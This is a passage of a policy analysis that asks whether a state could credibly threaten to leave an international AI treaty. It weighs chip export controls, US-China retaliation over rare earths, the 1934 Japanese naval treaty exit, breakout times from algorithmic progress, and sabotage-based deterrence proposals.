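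Who owns the chips in Abu Dhabi only partly determines what the Emirati government could use after an exit. Their location doesn't settle it either, because customers elsewhere can rent a cluster over the internet, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. The government might seize the American companies' data halls, but it would then have the hardware without the companies' staff and software. If it left the halls alone, it would keep G42's chips and lose the capacity rented in those halls. Either way, it could not make replacement chips. In the worked example, a state with no domestic production falls from 1 million chips to about 720,000 in two years, and its ratio to a growing rival becomes 1:43. A Gulf government could therefore hold out for a year or so with little visible harm, and it has the money to stockpile chips first, but its position would decline steadily after that.

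**States that mostly rent** would have the least time before a cut-off hurt them. Most countries are in this position, and some rich ones lean towards it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that Britain and Germany, once strong in scientific supercomputing, play only marginal roles in AI clusters. Europe 2031 assumes that Europe will own about 5% of the world's compute in 2031. Premise 2 is nearly true for states that rent. Their services could stop before the government could respond, and they couldn't turn to the usual remedy of buying chips, because those would be cut off too.

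The harm depends on what the country used the computing for. If a few ministries used it to translate documents, the loss is sudden but small, and C stays low. If banks and hospitals ran on it, the first week could be worse than anything China would face in two years. So the same government might bluff less convincingly each year, as more of its economy depends on rented AI.

**States with a single chokepoint** still import most of what they need. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea has SK Hynix and Samsung, and Taiwan has TSMC. All three buy American-designed chips for their data centres and use American clouds. South Korea is the least exposed, because Samsung makes both memory and advanced processors and could in time make AI chips designed in South Korea. Taiwan needs Dutch machines to expand its factories and American software to design chips for them.

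The Dutch government could stop the sale of the machines needed to make every leading AI chip, but the Netherlands has no factory that could use them to make such chips. If its suppliers cut it off, its data centres would run short of chips about as soon as those of any other European country.

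## Whether suppliers would carry out a cut-off

The prospect of a cut-off, however damaging, keeps a government in a treaty only if the government expects suppliers to impose the cut-off and maintain it (premise 3 of the dependence argument). In the earlier illustration, the minister's government stays only if it thinks the chance of this is above one in four. The best evidence of what suppliers would do is how the United States and its allies have treated China since 2022.

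### Power over a hub

Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how ordinary commerce gives some governments the power to coerce others. Networks of finance, data and production tend to grow unevenly, because newcomers join the hub that most others already use. After a few decades, most of the traffic runs through a handful of companies, which built their hubs for profit. A government with jurisdiction over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

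One of their main cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012, after the United States pressed for the move and the European Union required it by law. In November 2018 it suspended Iranian banks again, although this time the EU opposed the American sanctions. Washington could do without allied agreement the second time because SWIFT could not risk American penalties.

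Three things have to be in place for a cut-off to work. First, the government needs legal power over the company at the hub and officials equipped to use it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States had agencies built to block payments but nothing similar for internet traffic, so it used the internet mainly for surveillance. Second, if the hubs are in several countries, their governments have to agree or one of them has to be able to force the rest. Third, the target must have few substitutes. Each use of a hub as a weapon gives other states a reason to build a way around it.

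The AI supply chain has as few suppliers as the account requires, at least for now. Those suppliers can see who is ordering, so they might notice a government stockpiling chips before it gives notice of withdrawal. Legal power and allied agreement are harder to judge from the industry's structure, but four years of export controls provide some evidence on both.

### What the suppliers have done

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, says the rules are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips that are critical for military advantage. On 2 December 2024 the bureau expanded the controls, adding eight entries to the control list and revising eight others,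 according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The changes cover high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, among other items.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) concerns a legal tool that gives Washington much of its reach. A foreign direct product rule applies American licensing law to goods that a company makes abroad with American technology or software. Because nearly all advanced chips and machines contain some American technology, the United States has some legal power over nearly every hub in the chain.

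Japan and the Netherlands took months to follow the American rules of October 2022. The Dutch government had withheld ASML's licence to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, but the company could still sell its older immersion machines there. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch controls on immersion machines in September, almost eleven months after the American rules. Chinese buyers used the delay, and their share of ASML's system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. The American rule of December 2024 exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands because they had their own controls, so both governments could still decide for themselves which of these exports to allow.

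This is good evidence that the allies can be brought to agree, but not that they would agree in time. If an AI treaty required three or four months' notice, a state's withdrawal would take effect long before a coalition that slow acted. Suppliers could agree on their response before anyone threatens to leave, but so far they have built their coalitions after the events that prompted them.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted overseas chip rentals, which Chinese companies had relied on for years to use chips they could not import. Under the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, data centres worldwide need an American licence to provide large volumes of advanced computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (ChinaTechNews.com, *China-US tech tensions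 flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Online retailers and social media companies are exempt (The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

Under the same rule, companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil must apply for licences to import advanced chips, because the department sees a higher risk there that the chips will go on to China. This may be the more telling part for premise 3, because Washington restricted supplies to five countries that are not its adversaries. But a licence requirement is much less severe than a refusal, and the real target was still China.

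### The November pact

Days before the summit, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains, part of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on those supply chains. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (Park Jeong-min, 2026) lists South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. The signatories promise stronger efforts to protect sensitive AI technology that could give a hostile actor a large military or intelligence advantage. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had yet to sign in mid-November, but American officials expected them to do so a week later.

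Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, called the declaration historic because the partners had agreed to treat the technology's security as a common responsibility. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes this as a "shared endeavour". The practical steps are more modest. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the partners will set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions.

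The wider Pax Silica initiative has the same weakness. By June 2026 it included 24 countries, Taiwan and the European Union, which signed that month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends it as the best-placed grouping of its kind, but reports the complaint that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. If a government planned to leave an AI treaty, its suppliers would therefore be meeting regularly, but none would have a known obligation to join a cut-off. The signatories' interests also differ, because Qatar and the Emirates are more likely to suffer a cut-off than to impose one.

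The pact could still indirectly raise p, the chance that the others carry out their response. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens by calling a reliable supply chain indispensable to its members' economic security. Helberg told the Hudson Institute that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash". If the partners find other sources for the minerals they buy from China, they will have less to fear from Chinese retaliation if they cut off supplies themselves.

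### Reasons to doubt the suppliers

A government that hoped the suppliers would back down could point to several cut-offs that Washington later eased.

| What the United States withheld | Began | Eased | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| American parts for ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company | April 2018 | July 2018 | Xi appealed to Trump; ZTE paid a $1 billion fine |
| Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China | April 2025 | July 2025 | Nvidia lobbied; trade talks resumed |
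| Chip-design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | China agreed to release more rare earths |
| Exports to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | September 2025 | November 2025 | China announced much wider rare-earth controls |
| Chips of the H200's class | October 2022 | January 2026 | Nvidia lobbied; Washington took a 25% levy |

Four of the five cases lasted about three months or less. These cases are a selection, and the core of the 2022 controls has held for four years. Chinese buyers still cannot get Nvidia's best chips or ASML's best machines. But the ZTE case counts against premise 3. ZTE announced within a month that it had ceased its main operations, which is the effect premise 2 predicts, and Trump then reversed the cut-off as a favour to Xi.

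Commercial pressure played a large part in the H200 decision. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Huang lobbied for months before the January change, and Washington then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It has since stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

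The company's influence may now be weaker. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November after a personal scandal, and that critics of China in Congress used it to push three bills that would restrict technology exports further. A state planning to leave the treaty would still have to forecast how much influence whoever sells the chips will have when it leaves.

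It would also have to guess which American officials will decide. The Commerce Department announced in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports, then did nothing until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the replacement and directed its release. Earlier in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Even if a president sincerely threatens a cut-off, a department may fail to enforce it, and chips may still get through via middlemen in other countries.

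### Retaliation

A supplier state weighs what it would gain by punishing the leaver against what it would lose. Cutting off most leavers would mean some lost sales, but China could do a supplier much more harm because it controls chokepoints of its own. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These metals are used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles.

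China responded to the American rule of December 2024 within a day by banning the export to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it required licences to export seven rare earths. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May. Washington responded by blocking sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the block in early July after China agreed to approve more exports.

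The second round went the same way on a larger scale. At the end of September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths. The United States had long controlled foreign-made semiconductor goods in a similar way. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, each side agreed to shelve its newest measure for a year, so the United States suspended its new rule about six weeks after introducing it.

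The truce is still running in early December 2026, but its suspensions are due to end within two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has extended its pause of the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended until 27 January. The licensing of the first seven rare earths has stayed in force throughout, as has a ban on dual-use exports to American military users, which Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) mentions.

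The truce has not prevented smaller restrictions either. In June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list, including two that are trying to produce rare earths in the United States. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes this as retaliation for a longer American list of Chinese military companies. China threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, and a foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

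Supplies to American buyers have recovered unevenly. A year after Busan, American rare-earth imports were still nearly 75% below their earlier level, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis summarised in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). But China shipped 512 tonnes of finished magnets to the United States in August 2026, only 13% less than a year before (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, wants faster and larger shipments before Washington considers another extension (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026). The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting gave no details of an extension (Nikkei Asia, *APEC live*, 2026).

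In the credibility test, mutual dependence lowers p, because suppliers who expect retaliation are less likely to act. It can also lower C, the loss from their response, because they may choose a milder penalty. The dependent state in the earlier table has S at 50, E at 60, C at 40 and p at 0.8. If fear of retaliation halves p to 0.4, leaving is worth 44, which is still less than S, so the threat remains a bluff. Leaving is also worth 44 if p stays at 0.8 but the suppliers impose a cut-off half as severe. If both happen, leaving is worth 52, which is more than S, and the threat becomes credible.

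Escalation could push C the other way. If both sides kept retaliating, the leaver might lose far more than AI chips, and China is more exposed than the United States to a general break in the semiconductor trade. The two rounds in 2025 suggest that a truce would come quickly, but two is a small sample, and in neither had China broken or left an arms control agreement. An American president might accept more economic damage to save a treaty than to keep a new blacklist rule.

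Retaliation also works on the coalition's weaker members. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. A few days later China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. A state with China's resources that left the treaty would not have to deter the United States from a cut-off if it could deter the Netherlands, whose consent matters for the lithography part.

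The minister's country has no such weapon, and neither do most states that rent their computing. Its best hope is that the suppliers might hesitate to cut it off, either for commercial reasons or because they value it as a friend.

### When there is little left to withhold

A state facing a cut-off can lose only what it still receives. Suppliers have already used up part of their leverage over China by withholding the best machines and chips, so C for a further cut-off is much smaller than China's total need for foreign technology would suggest.

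Beijing has taken some steps to keep C small. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that very few licensed H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China began to admit them case by case in August. Each buyer's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each by November. Chinese companies want more computing power than they have, so the government is accepting a real loss now to avoid depending on a supply that Washington could withdraw.

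There is a second way to use up leverage, and it applies even when C is large. The test so far has assumed that a state which stays in the treaty keeps its supplies. If it might lose them anyway, what should matter is how much leaving adds to the risk. Let p₁ be the chance of a cut-off if the state leaves and p₀ the chance if it stays. The threat is credible if

E − p₁C > S − p₀C, or equally E − S > (p₁ − p₀)C

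Suppose the dependent state puts p₁ at 0.8 and p₀ at 0.6. Leaving is still worth 28, but staying is now worth only 26, so the threat to leave, which was a bluff when p₀ was zero, is credible even though a cut-off is likely.

The November 2026 rule is therefore ambiguous evidence. It shows that Washington will restrict supplies even just before a summit, which should raise the estimate of p₁, the chance of being cut off after leaving, for any government thinking of leaving a treaty. But China, Malaysia and Brazil had not left any treaty, so the rule should also raise estimates of p₀, the chance of being cut off while staying. A supplier that wants its threats to keep others in an agreement must convince them that it will cut off those who leave and keep selling to those who stay. American policy since 2022 has done more to convince them of the first than of the second.

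### Do controls build bargaining power or spend it?

Supporters of export controls often defend them as preparation for a deal. They argue that a state that is winning a race has no reason to stop, so the United States should keep China behind and offer relief only as part of an agreement. Lifting the controls beforehand would be like disarming before arms control talks. The controls have already done most of their diplomatic harm, and lifting them would not undo all of it.

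The best evidence for this view is that Chinese companies and officials want relief from chip controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. The Busan truce also shows that the two governments can trade one control for another.

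Critics reply that controls lose their effect over time, because a customer that is denied chips has a strong reason to build its own supply. Huawei's fast-growing revenue from AI chips fits this account. Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from 95% to about 50% in the four years to May 2025. He had billions of dollars at stake, but Beijing's handling of the H200 supports his argument, since a government that turns away chips its own companies want has decided that replacing foreign chips is worth a large sacrifice. However, China had been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips since at least 2014, when it set up a national investment fund for the industry, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

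Some critics worry more about trust. They think the United States has plenty of leverage over China but very little credibility as a partner, and that export controls add leverage at the expense of credibility. The history gives them some support. Biden's officials told Beijing that national security controls were not open to negotiation. Trump has traded them for rare earths and a share of Nvidia's revenue, but never for a limit on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) shows how mixed the bargaining has become, with soybean purchases, the truce and a dialogue on AI all on Bessent's agenda in the same week.

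The argument for export controls is more persuasive about getting China to sign a treaty than about keeping it in one. Without a treaty, China faces a race in which it has perhaps a seventh of America's compute, which gives it a reason to negotiate. If the controls stayed in place after it signed, threatening China with them would give it no further reason to stay. The threat would work only if the treaty's terms had given China access to chips that it could then lose.

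The controls may also affect states differently. Each new restriction on China leaves suppliers with less to withhold from it later, but it also shows Gulf and South-East Asian governments that still import freely how far Washington is prepared to go. Premise 3 is therefore most likely to hold for rich importers without the power to retaliate, and the suppliers' record with China is a poor guide to how much such a state would suffer.

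### Japan and the naval treaty, 1934

Japan left an arms control treaty in the 1930s even though it depended heavily on American supplies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to three-fifths of what it allowed the United States or Britain. At preliminary talks in London in 1934, Japan demanded a common upper limit for all three navies. The other two countries refused, and on 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty ended on 31 December 1936.

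Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize* (1990), estimates that in the late 1930s Japan produced about 7% of the oil it consumed and imported about 80% from the United States and another 10% from the Dutch East Indies. Japan gave notice a few years earlier, in 1934, when the exact American share may have been different, but the navy that wanted to leave the treaty already ran on imported oil.

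The United States kept selling oil to Japan after Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty. Washington restricted aviation fuel only in July 1940, three years after Japan invaded China. Roosevelt froze Japanese assets on 26 July 1941, and oil shipments stopped from August, more than six and a half years after the notice. The trigger was Japan's move into southern Indochina, not its withdrawal from the treaty.

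Japan's threat in 1934 was credible despite its dependence on American oil, and the credibility test explains why. C was enormous, but Japan had little reason to expect a cut-off for leaving a treaty on the treaty's own terms. American oil companies wanted the sales during the Depression. The president also had no peacetime system for licensing such exports until Congress created one in July 1940, so Farrell and Newman's first condition, legal power that officials are ready to use, was missing. S was also low, because many Japanese naval officers thought the ratio was humiliating.

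Japan also used the time to stockpile oil. A 1934 law required oil importers to hold about six months' stock in the country, and by 1941 the stockpile would last about two years.

The Japanese case is weaker evidence against a cut-off that suppliers have promised in advance. Nobody told Japan in 1934 that it would lose its oil if it left the treaty, so its decision does not show how it would have responded to such a warning. The US government now has the laws, the officials and four years of practice that Roosevelt lacked, and far fewer companies make advanced AI chips than sold oil in 1934.

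A state that loses its supplies may fight rather than give in, as Japan did in 1941. Roosevelt's order freezing Japanese assets allowed some licensed oil sales, but officials refused to release the money to pay for them, and historians still disagree about how far he intended a complete embargo. Japan's leaders saw their stocks running down and chose to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, attacking Pearl Harbor on 7 December to protect the operation. By 1943 they had brought production there back to about three-quarters of its 1940 level. A captured chip factory would be much harder to run, because it needs foreign parts, software and engineers, so seizure would be a less attractive response to a chip embargo than it was to an oil embargo.

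## What the other parties would lose if a lagging state left

Even if the nineteen governments think the minister is probably bluffing, they might still call off the inspectors if his country's departure would be disastrous enough. The force of a threat is L, what the others would lose if the state left. By the earlier rule, they do better to concede when L times q, the chance that the state leaves, exceeds D, what they would lose by conceding. If D is 15 and L is 1,000, a 2% chance of departure is enough to justify conceding.

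Whether L could be that large for a lagging state, meaning one whose developers are behind the leader, depends on what the parties fear from advanced AI.

### Two kinds of danger

Some of the dangers are positional, meaning they depend on who is ahead. If governments fear that a rival's AI will give it better weapons, they will worry little about a state in second place until it is about to catch up. Other dangers are absolute, meaning they arise once anyone passes a certain level of capability. If governments fear a system that its own developers can't control, the fifth developer to build one could do as much harm as the first. Scher and colleagues take this second view in their draft agreement, which says that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) anywhere on earth "would be a threat to all Parties".

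If a state seven months behind the leader withdraws and starts training larger models than the cap allows, how much the other parties lose depends on what they fear. If they fear only the loss of their military advantage, they can keep the cap and watch, because the leading state can still lift its own limits if the leaver gets close and use its larger stock of chips to pull away again. Racing ahead would not help if they fear an uncontrollable system, since they would only be building that system themselves, probably sooner.

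| Reply to the exit | If the fear is losing military advantage | If the fear is an uncontrollable system |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cap and wait | safe until the leaver gets close | the leaver can still reach the dangerous level |
| Drop the cap and race | probably restores the lead | more developers head for the dangerous level |
| Concede the demand | seldom worth the price | worthwhile if the demand is harmless |
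| Stop the leaver by a cut-off or by force | a high cost for a small gain | may justify a very high cost |

The minister's demand for easier inspections would be a bad one to make in the second world. A government that fears an uncontrollable system would worry that his country could build one in the uninspected hall while remaining a member. D would then be nearly as large as L, and since q cannot exceed 1, qL would rarely exceed D. The other members would be more willing to agree if a state asked for money or a larger chip quota for hospitals. A very large L therefore helps a state win some concessions, but not those that would let it do what the others fear.

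In the first world, the leading state may have more room to wait than a seven-month gap implies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers a voluntary American slowdown, not a treaty, and argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute. Even if Chinese models matched American ones in quality, the United States could run roughly nine times as many. Parrack also estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times a Chinese rival's compute might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. But Parrack calls the lead illusory if China can copy American models or steal their weights.

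### How far behind the lagging states are

Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI found the same average gap since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Later figures are mostly close to this. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and it scores 162 on the index. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that score on 23 April, six months earlier. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's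 *America and China*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the main exception. It measured how long models with published weights took to match earlier proprietary scores, and found Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind. That is half the index's figure for the same model, so the estimate depends heavily on which scores are compared. All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, so the gap between the best models in each country may be wider than the gap between the public ones.

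A gap in months also depends on how fast the leader is moving. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 index points, or four months, since January 2026. It puts the frontier's trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that rate 8 points would take about seven months, so the frontier has probably been rising faster than its trend this year. If a treaty stopped the leaders and a leaver kept gaining 14 points a year, the leaver would close an 8-point gap in about seven months.

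A lagging state that left might not keep up its pace alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part obtained from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). A developer that relies on distillation can follow a leader closely but would have more trouble overtaking one that has stopped. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the Chinese lag may grow to nine months, partly because of a crackdown on distillation.

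Countries other than China are much further behind the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, but if both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. In the first case, a lagging state's departure would be nearly irrelevant. In the second, the other parties would have about two years to respond.

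### Reaching the level with fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Scher and colleagues round this to a threefold reduction each year.

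Suppose training a dangerous system takes 9 units of compute today, and a state that has just left the treaty has only 1. If the compute required falls threefold each year, the system will take 3 units after one year and 1 after two. The state's breakout time is therefore two years, even if it gets no new chips. In general, the time in years is the logarithm of the shortfall factor divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the requirement falls each year, here ln 9 / ln 3. The table gives the time in months for other shortfalls and for both ends of Ho and colleagues' range.

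| Compute needed today, as a multiple of what the state has | Need halves every 5 months | Need falls threefold a year | Need halves every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 | 12 | 22 |
| 9 times | 16 | 24 | 44 |
| 27 times | 24 | 36 | 67 |

The chips would wear out in the meantime, but this would add little delay. If the state lost 15% of its compute a year, as in the earlier example of a cut-off, two years would become two years and four months.

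The starting shortfall is the least certain number in this calculation, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. Parrack's nine-to-one ratio compares the two countries' total stocks, so it does not mean that China has a ninth of what it would need. Algorithms may also improve more slowly for a state with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale, and that progress for small models has been far slower than researchers had assumed.

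The fall in compute requirements also depends on research that the treaty may stop. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that makes training more efficient, largely because each year of it would force inspectors to monitor clusters a third the size of those they monitored the year before. If all members complied, a state that left would have to make its own discoveries, and its two-year wait could become much longer. The minister's treaty restricts only the size of training runs, so members would keep improving their methods and the state that left could use whatever they published. A single discovery can also shorten the wait abruptly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A discovery that large would reduce a ninefold shortfall to a factor of 1.25.

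Published weights help a departing state more directly, because it can skip the training. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights later that month for anyone to download, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A government with enough chips to run such a model starts only months behind the frontier, even if it has no AI developer of its own. It can adapt the model with far less computing power than the original training took. Distillation is less dependable after an exit, because the companies that own the stronger models can close the departing state's accounts, though the state keeps whatever it has already copied.

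A state's ability to copy published models makes its exit most alarming when the dangerous level of capability is slightly above the best of those models. If that level is far beyond any existing model, the state still has most of the work to do. If a downloadable model has already reached it, leaving adds little to the harm the state could do as a member.

### Why a more dangerous exit can be less believable

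The more the other parties would lose from an exit (L), the harsher the penalties they would be willing to impose and the more retaliation they would accept, so C and p may both rise with L. The state under embargo in the earlier credibility table had S at 20, E at 30, C at 5 and p at 0.8. Its threat was credible because its suppliers had little left to withhold. If the others could also sabotage its data centres and this raised C to 20, leaving would be worth 14, less than S, and the threat would become a bluff.

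The draft by Scher and colleagues would write such penalties into the treaty. Its Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that any state or other actor is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the agreement's restrictions. These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies a party should first try trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The party must publicly explain its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Under Article XV, former members remain subject to Article XII, so a state would not be protected from these actions by leaving the treaty.

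Scher and colleagues want these actions spelled out because an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and they cite the strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent. They acknowledge the danger of escalation and of governments using the article as a pretext. Their safeguard is a review by the treaty's Executive Council, but the review takes place after the attack. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each would be judging its own strikes.

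The draft bases the right to act on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies where "an armed attack occurs", but many lawyers would dispute that a training run comes close to one. A state that had left would also no longer be bound by the promise the parties would make not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation. If that state had nuclear weapons, the others might doubt their own willingness to attack it, and the state might doubt it too. In the example with C at 20, the embargoed state stays only if it puts the chance of sabotage above one in two.

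Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that the threat of sabotage can deter bids for AI dominance without a treaty. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that makes such a bid can expect rivals to disrupt it, first perhaps by covertly degrading a training run and ultimately by striking data centres. The rivals have reason to act because the developers may lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate other states. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the AI powers are already in this position, but that keeping it stable would take clear escalation ladders, more openness about data centres, and sites far from cities.

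This kind of deterrence is meant to stop states from building dangerous AI, not from leaving a treaty. A state could withdraw, train models somewhat above the cap and stop short of whatever would lead its rivals to attack. It would have to guess where that line was, and Hendrycks and colleagues list defining the thresholds and watching rival projects among the hard problems of their scheme. Guessing would get harder each year as dangerous training needed fewer chips and smaller buildings.

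Sabotage may also delay a leaver only briefly. If an attack destroyed two-thirds of the leaver's chips and its compute needs were falling by two-thirds a year, the attack would set it back one year. The attackers would then have to strike again or hope the first strike had changed the government's mind.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes how such an attack could lead to war. It considers a Chinese or Russian strike on an American superintelligence project, but much of its reasoning would apply in the other direction. An attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited, since both sides want to avoid nuclear war. Cyberattacks and conventional weapons make an attempt more tempting because they seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. If the attacker was wrong, a strike meant to prevent a catastrophe would cause a catastrophic war.

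### Would a state that accepts the danger leave?

Katzke and Futerman's main argument gives the other parties another reason, unrelated to chips, to doubt an exit threat. Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and act rationally to survive. They do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should reject the race.

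An AI that could defeat a great power's military could break nuclear deterrence, so rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the developers lost control, the system would also threaten the state that built it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overturn their own country's political system. A state would have to avoid all three dangers to gain anything from the race.

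Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The illustrative numbers below represent how much a state values each outcome.

| Game and choice | Others keep the agreement | Others race |
|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma: stay | 4 | 1 |
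| Trust dilemma: leave and race | 3 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: stay | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: leave and race | 4 | 2 |

In the trust dilemma, a state's threat to leave and race is a bluff if the others are keeping the agreement, because its payoff would be 3 instead of 4 even if nobody punished it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same threat is credible unless the others add a penalty. But in the trust dilemma, if the state thinks there is a chance r that the others are secretly racing, staying is worth 4 − 3r and leaving is worth 3 − r, so it does better to leave once r is above one half.

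Governments may disagree about which game they are in. A government that thinks its engineers could easily control a superintelligence, and that nobody would dare to attack it, sees a prisoner's dilemma and may well mean its threat to leave. Finke expects the signatories of an AI agreement to regard the risk much as governments regarded nuclear war in the 1960s, but allows that they could be less convinced of the danger. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A state's signature would be some evidence that it was worried, though a state that signed to get chips might never have been.

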